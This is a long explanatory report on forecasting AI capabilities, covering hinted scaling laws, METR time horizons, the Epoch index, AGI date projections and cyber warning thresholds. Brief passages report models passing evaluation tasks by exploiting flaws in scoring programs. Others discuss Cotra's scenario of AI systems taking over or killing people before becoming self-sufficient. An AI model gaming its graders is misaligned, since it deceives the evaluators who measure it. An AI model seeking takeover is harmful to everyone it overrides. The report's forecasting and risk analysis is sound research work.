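Here C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds into a probability. L and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve, and another parameter, F, is the minimum possible score. The researchers fit all six parameters to the small models' scores at every hint level. They then set H to zero and enter the larger model's compute.

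The law assumes that, above the floor, a given amount of help is equivalent to the same amount of compute at every score. This was only roughly true of the Delphi models. The largest departures were near the floor, which is a weakness because the small models' unhinted scores are also near the floor.

A hint is also informative only if models of different ability use it differently. Van Adrichem and colleagues show this with a deliberately useless hint, which gives the model the final answer with probability H. At H = 0.5, every model that can't solve the problems unaided scores 50 percent, however close it is to solving them. They prove that such hints can't improve a forecast. Partial solutions can be informative because a model that nearly has the ability can finish more of them than a model that is far from it.

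### The forecast across a thousandfold gap

The most accurate Delphi forecast used a third type of hint, in which a stronger model, the teacher, influenced each word as the weaker model wrote it. Van Adrichem and colleagues used this hint because written solutions barely helped the weaker Delphi models. Below 10²² FLOP, these models scored at most 12 percent even when they could read the whole solution up to the final answer.

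The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the full solution in its prompt. A language model gives every possible token a numerical score, called a logit, before choosing one. The researchers multiplied the teacher's logits by H and added them to the small model's. Raising H from 0, where the small model writes alone, increases the teacher's influence until the teacher in effect writes the answer.

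This method used models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP to forecast the GSM8K score of a 10²³ FLOP model. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9 percent. A standard curve fitted to the same small models without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low. The forecast was still 12 points too low when the fit included models with up to 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the target's compute.

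The forecast's accuracy did not depend on one particular choice of small models. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the forecast with nine sets, starting with the three smallest models and adding larger ones. The average error was 3.3 points and the largest was 6.6. But they had trained most of the small models three times with different random seeds and averaged the scores. With one seed for each amount of compute, the average error rose to 10.2 points. A developer using the method should therefore budget for repeated small runs, which cost little compared with the large run.

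The test was retrospective, since the large model already existed. The researchers also chose the form of their law after seeing how scores behaved across the whole series, so they had more information than someone making a real forecast. A forecast published before anyone trained the target model would be stronger evidence.

### Results on other model families

The two methods that show part of a written solution need no teacher, so van Adrichem and colleagues could also test them on four released model families from the Qwen and Gemma series, using AIME (a mathematics competition) and Humanity's Last Exam. They fitted a separate law for each method and averaged the two forecasts. Across Delphi and these families, the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for standard curves. The averaged forecast was more accurate than the standard curve in 17 of 19 comparisons.

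The difference is large partly because a standard curve can fail badly when it has only near-zero scores to fit. When fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the standard curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score close to 100 percent on AIME. The actual score was about 12 percent, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

Averaging may have helped for reasons that won't always apply. On Delphi, one of the two methods forecast too low and the other too high over long distances, so their errors partly cancelled. A forecaster can't be sure in advance that the errors will have opposite signs next time.

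For their main results, van Adrichem and colleagues left out combinations of model family and test in which every model scored zero, because prediction would be trivial, and those in which every model scored above zero. But someone who sees only the small models doesn't know whether the largest will also fail, so the all-zero cases would be a useful check on whether a method falsely predicts new abilities. The researchers report some of the excluded combinations separately, including Qwen2.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, where scores ranged only from 2.1 to 3.2 percent and the largest model did worse than four of the five smaller ones.

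Some further evidence suggests that hinted scores measure much the same ability as the original test. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to rank seven models that scored between 0.06 and 0.81 percent on AIME. One hinted attempt per problem recovered the true order about as well as five unhinted attempts. However, showing the whole solution made the ranking much less accurate.

The main limit the researchers acknowledge is a shortage of suitable models. Only one of their five model families, Delphi, was built as a series with a single recipe, so they could not tell how much of the remaining error came from the method. They also did not test forecasts of dangerous abilities or of tasks in which an agent takes many actions. For such tasks, a hint could in principle replay the first part of a successful attempt and let the model finish.

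The teacher method requires a teacher that divides text into the same tokens as the small models and is clearly better at the task. For the Qwen and Gemma families, van Adrichem and colleagues tried using a larger model from the same family with the solution in its prompt, and judged the resulting forecasts to be poor. They did not explore other ways of choosing or preparing a teacher in any depth.

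### Other methods from 2026

Three other methods from 2026 use different information. Patel, Reddy and colleagues measure how well a model predicts each successive token of an expert's solution (*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, 2026). A typical measure is how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely choices. They calculate 80 such measures and select those that predict performance best on tasks or earlier stages of training where they already have results.

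To test forecasts during training, Patel and colleagues used saved copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further on. Across ten multiple-choice tasks, the average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. However, the new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tasks, and on OpenBookQA it was off by 6.9 points while the forecast from compute was almost exact.

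Patel and colleagues also ranked 18 models on six hard reasoning tests. Their rankings correlated with the true ones at 0.81, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss. This shows that the measures carry information about difficult tasks, but the test only compared existing models. Patel and colleagues have not shown that the measures can forecast scores on such tasks or predict a larger model's performance from smaller models.

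In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to forecast another model's task scores. It learned from 9,504 records of how scores changed during training, from 144 training runs and 66 tasks. For a new model, the network takes the scores from the first fifth of training and the model's loss on individual tokens, then predicts the remaining scores. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve, even though the researchers gave the standard curve the model's true future loss.

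The predictor also worked on models much larger than those in its training data, on a different architecture, and on 13 tasks it had not seen. It gives a range as well as a single forecast. Its 80 percent ranges contained the true score 77.6 percent of the time, so a user can tell fairly well when a forecast is uncertain.

But most of the predictor's success depends on informative early scores. Hu and colleagues found that about 90 percent of the improvement over standard curves came from learning the patterns in past scores, and only 10 percent from the losses on individual tokens. If performance stays at chance for the first fifth of training, the predictor has much less information to use. It might still predict a late rise that resembles one in its training data, but an unprecedented rise would be harder to predict. In addition, all 66 tasks were classification tasks, in which a model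 chooses between given answers.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well the best models do with a given amount of compute. Zhang and colleagues collected scores for thousands of models after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve that 98 percent of models should fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, the curve reached 54 percent on the hardest problems in the MATH mathematics benchmark.

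Zhang and colleagues then checked whether 98 percent of the next few months' models stayed below the curve, as intended. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of that target. On the hard maths problems, later models exceeded the curve too often, because developers kept getting better results from the same compute. The researchers deliberately compared models within the same range of compute, so the test shows how well the curve holds over time, but not whether it would hold for a model larger than any in the data.

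| Source | What the forecaster needs | How far the test went |
|---|---|---|
| van Adrichem and colleagues, with a teacher | Small models with several seeds, correct solutions and a stronger model | 1,000 times the compute |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Many answers to each problem from a series of models | Reliable up to about 100 times the compute |
| Patel and colleagues | Expert solutions and early copies of the model | 18 times the training steps, within one run |
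| Hu and colleagues | Records of many past runs and scores from the first fifth of a new one | Five times the training, within one run |
| Zhang and colleagues | Scores and compute for thousands of released models | Later models within the same range of compute |

The errors are not directly comparable, because the tasks and models differ. Only the first two methods forecast a larger model's ability from smaller models, so a developer can use them before committing to an expensive training run. The methods of Patel and Hu require a run that has already begun, but could still give a safety team notice before it finishes.

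### What the forecaster must already know

For all of these methods, someone must already have named the ability and written a test for it. The hinted method also needs a correct solution to each problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues used an existing AI model to get solutions for Humanity's Last Exam, and they kept only 176 of the 2,500 questions, partly because each one needed a solution that a grader had marked correct. If no current model can do a task at all, human experts have to write the solutions.

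These forecasts therefore answer one version of the claim that abilities emerge unforecastably. Small models can score zero on a task and still contain information about what larger ones will do. On school maths, the right test revealed that information. The result doesn't help forecast an ability that nobody has listed, which is the case that worries people who expect a surprise.

Post-training can also change a model's abilities after a correct forecast. The Delphi models were base models, trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were already close to the best post-trained models on a test of knowledge, but far below them on hard maths and on following instructions. A forecast for a base model may therefore be nearly right about the finished system's knowledge but greatly underestimate its ability to solve problems.

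Training methods can change a great deal within a few years. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score within reach of a 13-billion-parameter model on the hard maths problems rose from 3 percent in 2022 to 94 percent in 2026. Post-training is only one possible cause, since developers also changed the training text and compute they used for models of that size. A forecaster in 2022 who knew a future model's exact size but assumed that training methods would stay the same would have missed almost all of the improvement.

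## Extrapolating trends across frontier models

Forecasting a large model's performance from smaller ones requires training records that outsiders rarely see. Outsiders can instead plot the scores of the best released models by date and extend the line. This trend also reflects improvements in training methods, but it is hard to find a benchmark that stays useful for long. Epoch AI notes that models tend to saturate a benchmark, or score near its maximum, within one to three years, after which the benchmark can't measure further progress.

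Forecasters mostly use two measures that last longer. One is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures task difficulty, and a model usually finishes the tasks several times faster than a person would.

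METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task several times. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results, which is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon comes from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β).

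Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.6. The curve then predicts that the model will complete 98 percent of one-minute tasks and 30 percent of 48-hour tasks. But no task in the collection is longer than 30 hours, so the 48-hour prediction is an extrapolation.

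These rates are averages over very different tasks. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The best models' horizons have grown as follows:

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
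| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026, when METR added it | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The first three rows predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and changed those of earlier models less.

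The estimated growth rate depends on the trend line's start date. When METR (2026) revised its collection of tasks in January, it calculated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the old tasks, the last two figures were 165 and 109 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper.

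### How much the estimates depend on the tasks

Oddly, a model can get a longer 50 percent horizon by failing easy tasks. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's result as if it had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the easy failures had flattened the fitted curve and so raised the predicted success rate on long tasks. Its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

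A few tasks can also have a large effect on a model's estimated horizon. Excluding publicly available tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the model is good at that type of problem. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique focused on the few tasks behind part of the chart, gives an earlier example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours.

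The human times are uncertain too. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks listed at eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80 percent of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Tasks probably rank among the longest partly because their lengths were overestimated, so the best models' estimated horizons are probably too long. METR tentatively suggests a correction of about 30 percent, but can't rule out anything from zero to 60 percent.

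Each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

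This could explain part of the recent acceleration. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the horizon at 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, so most of that rise was in the easy range. But it can't explain all of the acceleration. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, nine months later, the horizon rose from about one hour to 4.9 hours, doubling about every four months. That entire rise was beyond the range where Fithian found little change in difficulty.

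### How Epoch AI puts different tests on one scale

The ECI does not use human working time. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using a curve of the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where s is the steepness of that benchmark's curve. As Epoch AI explains, the index links 41 benchmarks through models that have taken more than one of them.

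Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on an easy test and a new model scores 50 percent on a hard one, but the two have never taken the same test. A third model scores 88 percent on the easy test and 12 percent on the hard one. If s is 1 for both tests, 88 percent puts the third model 2 units above the easy test's difficulty, and 12 percent puts it 2 units below the hard test's difficulty. The hard test is therefore 4 units harder, and the new model is 4 units more capable than the old one.

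This works only to the extent that abilities rise together, as a general factor would imply. Unusual strengths in the third model would distort the comparison. With many models and benchmarks, such quirks partly cancel out.

On this scale, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 (March 2023) 125.8 points, o1 (December 2024) 142.3, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. Scores rose about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1, and about 14 a year from o1 to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's estimates of the recent rate are 14 and 15 points a year.

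The two measures show much the same trend. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, as a rule of thumb, five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because both measures depend heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

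### A steady index and abrupt benchmarks

Scores on a single benchmark can rise far more abruptly than the index. FrontierMath Tier 4 originally had 50 research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5 percent of them in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The correction means the two scores are not exactly comparable, but it can't account for most of the rise.

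Performance on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, has also jumped recently. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports much higher scores from Astra, even when the model has to answer without writing out its reasoning.

The steepness of a benchmark's curve helps explain such leaps. Epoch AI points out that when the curve is steep, a little extra ability raises the score a lot and the benchmark soon saturates. Here are two invented tests of equal difficulty, one with a steepness of 0.4 per ECI point and the other 0.1:

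| Index | Steep test | Shallow test |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4% | 31% |
| 154 | 17% | 40% |
| 158 | 50% | 50% |
| 162 | 83% | 60% |
| 166 | 96% | 69% |

If the index rises by 16 points a year, each row is three months after the one above it. In six months, the score on the steep test goes from 17 to 83 percent, although the index keeps rising at the same rate.

Someone who knew the steep test's difficulty and steepness could have forecast the leap. In practice, forecasters must estimate both from models that score above zero, so for a very hard test they could estimate either one only when the rise was about to begin. The index is therefore a better guide to the general pace of progress than to when models will solve a particular set of problems.

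### Is the trend speeding up?

The steady public index may no longer reflect the models developers have. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published its findings on November 5, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

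That estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. Naam adds that Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came partly from catching up with its competitors.

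Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's reservations that the index may exaggerate the improvement, because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. An outsider therefore has to choose between a public trend that may be out of date and a faster one that depends on trusting METR.

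### When might AI complete a month of work?

In 2025, METR projected that AI would be able to complete month-long tasks by 2030. Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025) gives the length of such a task as about 167 hours of human work. We can redo the projection from the 16-hour horizon that METR added to its chart in May 2026. The number of doublings required is

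log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

That takes about 300 days if the doubling time is 89 days, which gives March 2027. A doubling time of four months, in line with the recent rise in the ECI, gives June 2027. The long-run doubling time of about seven months gives April 2028.

The starting point is as uncertain as the rate. Replacing 16 hours with either end of METR's interval gives:

| Horizon in May 2026 | 89 days a doubling | Four months | Seven months |
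|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | May 2027 | October 2027 | November 2028 |
| 16 hours | March 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 55 hours | September 2026 | November 2026 | April 2027 |

The dates now span more than two years, and the earliest has already passed. This range understates the uncertainty, because METR's intervals do not include errors in the human task times or in the choice of curve.

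The 16 hours is also a lower bound. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, but few of its tasks were too hard for the best models. Lee quotes a tweet by the METR researcher David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

How METR scores cheating matters more as horizons lengthen. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, so METR's reviewers check suspicious runs and re-mark them. Suppose a model passes half of its runs on 16-hour tasks, but a fifth of those passes involved cheating. If METR counts the cheating runs as failures, the success rate falls to 40 percent. Assuming the model's success curve has the same slope as Opus 4.6's, its horizon would then fall from 16 hours to about 8.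 If horizons double every four months, that would move the forecast from June to October 2027.

Requiring greater reliability has a larger effect. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80 percent horizon of about 4 hours. Reaching a working month from there takes 5.4 doublings, which puts the date at February 2028 if each doubling takes four months.

METR published longer tasks and new results on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes some capabilities as still improving exponentially. So METR's longer tasks have not yet shown a plateau, at least on work that a computer can check.

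### Horizons on real work

A 167-hour horizon would not mean that a model could replace an employee for a month. METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, and someone who already knows the project might be much faster. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria for success. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks rarely involve other people or scarce resources, and rarely penalise mistakes. He therefore concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers.

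Data from inside AI companies now allow a partial check on time horizons inferred from benchmarks. Naam estimates that AI systems succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. The horizons inferred from benchmarks are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

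A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real work followed the same trend as the benchmark, doubling every four months, it would be about 20 months behind. Naam thinks the gap is widening, in which case the delay would keep growing.

The published figures partly support him. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If we take the middle of each range as typical and fit the type of curve METR uses, the 50 percent horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months. The 80 percent horizon, however, grew only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

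This calculation is crude because it uses two points for each month and extends the curve to much shorter tasks. But it shows how both sides could be right, since agents may be getting much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. A horizon measured at a single success rate would not show the difference.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

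Judgement may be further behind. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. The results don't yet show how fast judgement is improving, which an extrapolation would require.

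### How earlier forecasts turned out

Several forecasts of specific scores have been too low. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best AI to score 14 percent in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored 33 percent on one set of those problems.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra made the same kind of error, even though she used METR's trend and allowed for some acceleration. In January 2026, she forecast a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February. By March, she considered her forecast much too conservative, though she did not take the 12 hours literally (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Mythos Preview entered her range in May, more than seven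 months before the end of the year.

Forecasts missed by more on tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers forecast that the time horizon on such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon in 2026 is probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because Astra nearly saturated the tests, but even its lower limit of 8 minutes exceeds the forecast for 2028.

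Other forecasts overestimated progress. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* projected that by about now AI would complete software tasks that take people months. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that the most powerful available models can do tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. That length would have to double more than twice to reach one month. The AI Futures Project itself judged progress to be slower than in its scenario.

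On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for "weakly general AI" also moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, to August 2028. This is a change of opinion rather than a failed forecast, since nobody will know the right date until a system meets the site's criteria.

In November 2026, opinions shifted towards earlier dates again. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, expects an intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop of AI improving AI, "in 2027 after all". Zvi considers METR's findings at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Reality can be behind *AI 2027* on the length of tasks and ahead of it on the speed of research, so judging the scenario as a whole does little to show which of its trends to extrapolate.

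In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth in horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of developers' compute, because developers could then no longer increase reinforcement learning compute so quickly. Growth in the public ECI had not slowed by September 2026, but the forecast runs through 2027.

These cases are too few and too different to show that forecasters usually err in one direction. But they suggest that a forecast's range should be wider than the scatter of past points around the trend line, because several misses came from changes in the rate.

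### From a score to a date for AGI

People who accept the same measurements give very different dates for AGI. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected a "weakly general" system in 2028 and the "first general AI system" in 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Their definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

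To get from METR's trend to any of these dates, a forecaster must decide how long a horizon would be enough. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, three possible answers give:

| Task length required | Doublings | Four months each | Seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | September 2028 | June 2030 |
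| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | October 2029 | May 2032 |

Requiring AGI to complete ten-year tasks instead of one-month tasks makes the tasks 120 times as long but delays the forecast date by only 28 months at the faster rate. If the exponential trend continued, people could disagree widely about the required task length and still expect AGI in the same decade.

The larger disagreement is about whether any horizon on these tasks would be enough. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that METR's original study, commonly read as evidence that AGI will arrive within five years, provides little evidence about AGI except against the most aggressive forecasts. One of the study's main authors similarly thinks that many people overstate the precision of its measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support (METR,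 2026).

The time-horizon trend does not measure long-term memory, which the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues requires. METR does not count solving a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, so longer horizons may eventually require something like memory. But a developer might meet that need with notes and files that the model consults, and the horizon would rise without the model gaining long-term memory.

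Definitions based on jobs leave a similar gap. METR's main tasks come with the question already chosen, so the horizon could pass 167 hours in 2027 while models still chose poor research questions. To predict when AGI will arrive under such a definition, a forecaster would need a separate data series on judgement, which METR has only just begun to measure.

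## Setting warning thresholds before they are reached

Someone who has to give a warning can prepare it without predicting when AGI will arrive. They can name an ability that would change what people should do, choose a test for it, and write down in advance how they will respond if a system passes. Some AI developers already do this, and in 2026 an OpenAI model crossed the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks.

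### Replacing "AGI" with named abilities

Helen Toner argued in a 2026 essay that people should stop using the term "AGI", which she calls a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When every AI system was narrow, the differences between those ideas hardly mattered, because the term gave a clear enough sense of the direction of progress. Today's systems exceed some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'.

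Toner finds that people mostly use "AGI" either to say that AI still has a lot of room to improve, or to predict that the world will change once AGI arrives. She recommends that people making this prediction name the milestone that would cause the change and explain why. For example, fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, while AI as adaptable as people could cause massive job losses. Her list also includes AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and conscious AI. Naming a milestone doesn't always make it measurable, since there is no agreed test for consciousness.

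Ajeya Cotra developed the idea of a self-sufficient AI population in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defines it as a set of AI systems, with their chips, robots and power supply, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At the start of 2026, she thought one might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

Cotra's milestone of a self-sufficient AI population depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI systems could run power stations but people still ran them, the AI population would not be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this an advantage because she expects companies to automate the whole supply chain within a couple of years of being able to, and anyone who doubts that has a substantive disagreement with her about the future. She chose the milestone because AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient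 would also destroy themselves.

AI self-sufficiency would make a poor warning threshold. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do a few jobs and nobody knows how easily AI could replace them. She also thinks AI systems could take over while they still depended on people for physical work, so safeguards have to be in place before AI is self-sufficient. An observer would do better to track the steps towards self-sufficiency, such as robots that repair power equipment unaided.

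### From a harm to a testing schedule

We can turn a milestone into a warning by starting from the harm and working back. Suppose a regulator is worried that criminals will use AI to break into hospital networks. A model that could carry out an intrusion with little expert guidance would make this possible. She tests models on hacking tasks that take a skilled person a known length of time, and judges that the danger begins when a model completes eight-hour tasks 80 percent of the time.

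Her warning level must be lower than eight hours because safeguards take time to build. If they take four months and she tests every two months, a model could pass the warning level just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. She therefore needs six months' notice:

warning level = threshold × 2^(−notice / doubling time)

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber tasks like these. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The regulator's warning level would be 4.8 hours using the earlier estimate and 3.3 hours using the later one.

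If she chose 4.8 hours and the faster rate was correct, models would go from the warning level to the threshold in about three and a half months, which is too little time to build the safeguards even if she noticed the warning at once. Testing every month would reduce the notice she needs to five months and let her set the warning level at 3.8 hours instead of 3.3. More frequent tests can therefore keep a developer from taking costly precautions too early.

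The formula assumes steady progress, but progress comes in steps, with each new model. If one model can complete three-hour tasks and its successor can complete tasks four times as long, the successor will pass the warning level and the threshold at the same time. Testing the successor during training might reveal this in time. Developers can also prepare for a threshold before any model reaches the warning level. For example, when none of its models had yet reached its "High" level for cyber ability, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new one could.

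### Why a test result is a lower bound

A test shows what a model can do with the prompts, tools and budget that the tester provides. Choosing these to bring out as much ability as possible is called elicitation, and poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is.

AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt under this limit, and all six on every attempt without it. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in larger tests, which simulate attacks on company networks, and thinks a bigger budget would probably improve results further.

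The model itself can also improve after a test. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before release, then received a newer version. The newer version solved one of AISI's two simulated networks in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. A developer that keeps training a model after testing it can't assume that the result still holds.

Ten attempts also leave a wide margin of error. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent, so the regulator would need many more attempts to tell whether a model had reached a 50 percent threshold. The written rule should therefore specify the number of attempts as well as the pass mark. If the regulator expected better tools to double the length of task a model could complete, she could halve her warning level from 3.3 hours to about 1.6.

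The result is a lower bound only for tasks like those in the test. A model can do well because it saw the answers in training. AISI's simulated networks are also small and have no active defenders, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected hospital.

### Compute thresholds in law

All these tests need an existing model, but a law can apply to a planned model if the law's threshold is based on training compute. The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts and prepare to comply.

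Compute is a loose guide to ability because developers keep learning to use it more efficiently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that required 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would then require about 10²⁴ in 2026, well below the EU's threshold. Other estimates cited in the paper range from a 1.5-fold annual gain in efficiency for small models to a tenfold gain for the whole training process.

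The difference is also large for models with equal compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on the ECI. Tripling efficiency each year should therefore add about 7 points a year without any extra compute, or 21 points after three years, which is nearly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Training compute also leaves out the compute used to run a model, which determined the result on GPT-5.5's sixth task. A legal threshold is therefore more useful for deciding which developers must run tests than which models are dangerous.

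### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, links levels of dangerous ability to safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't know about. It also qualifies if it can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it applied the level to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution.

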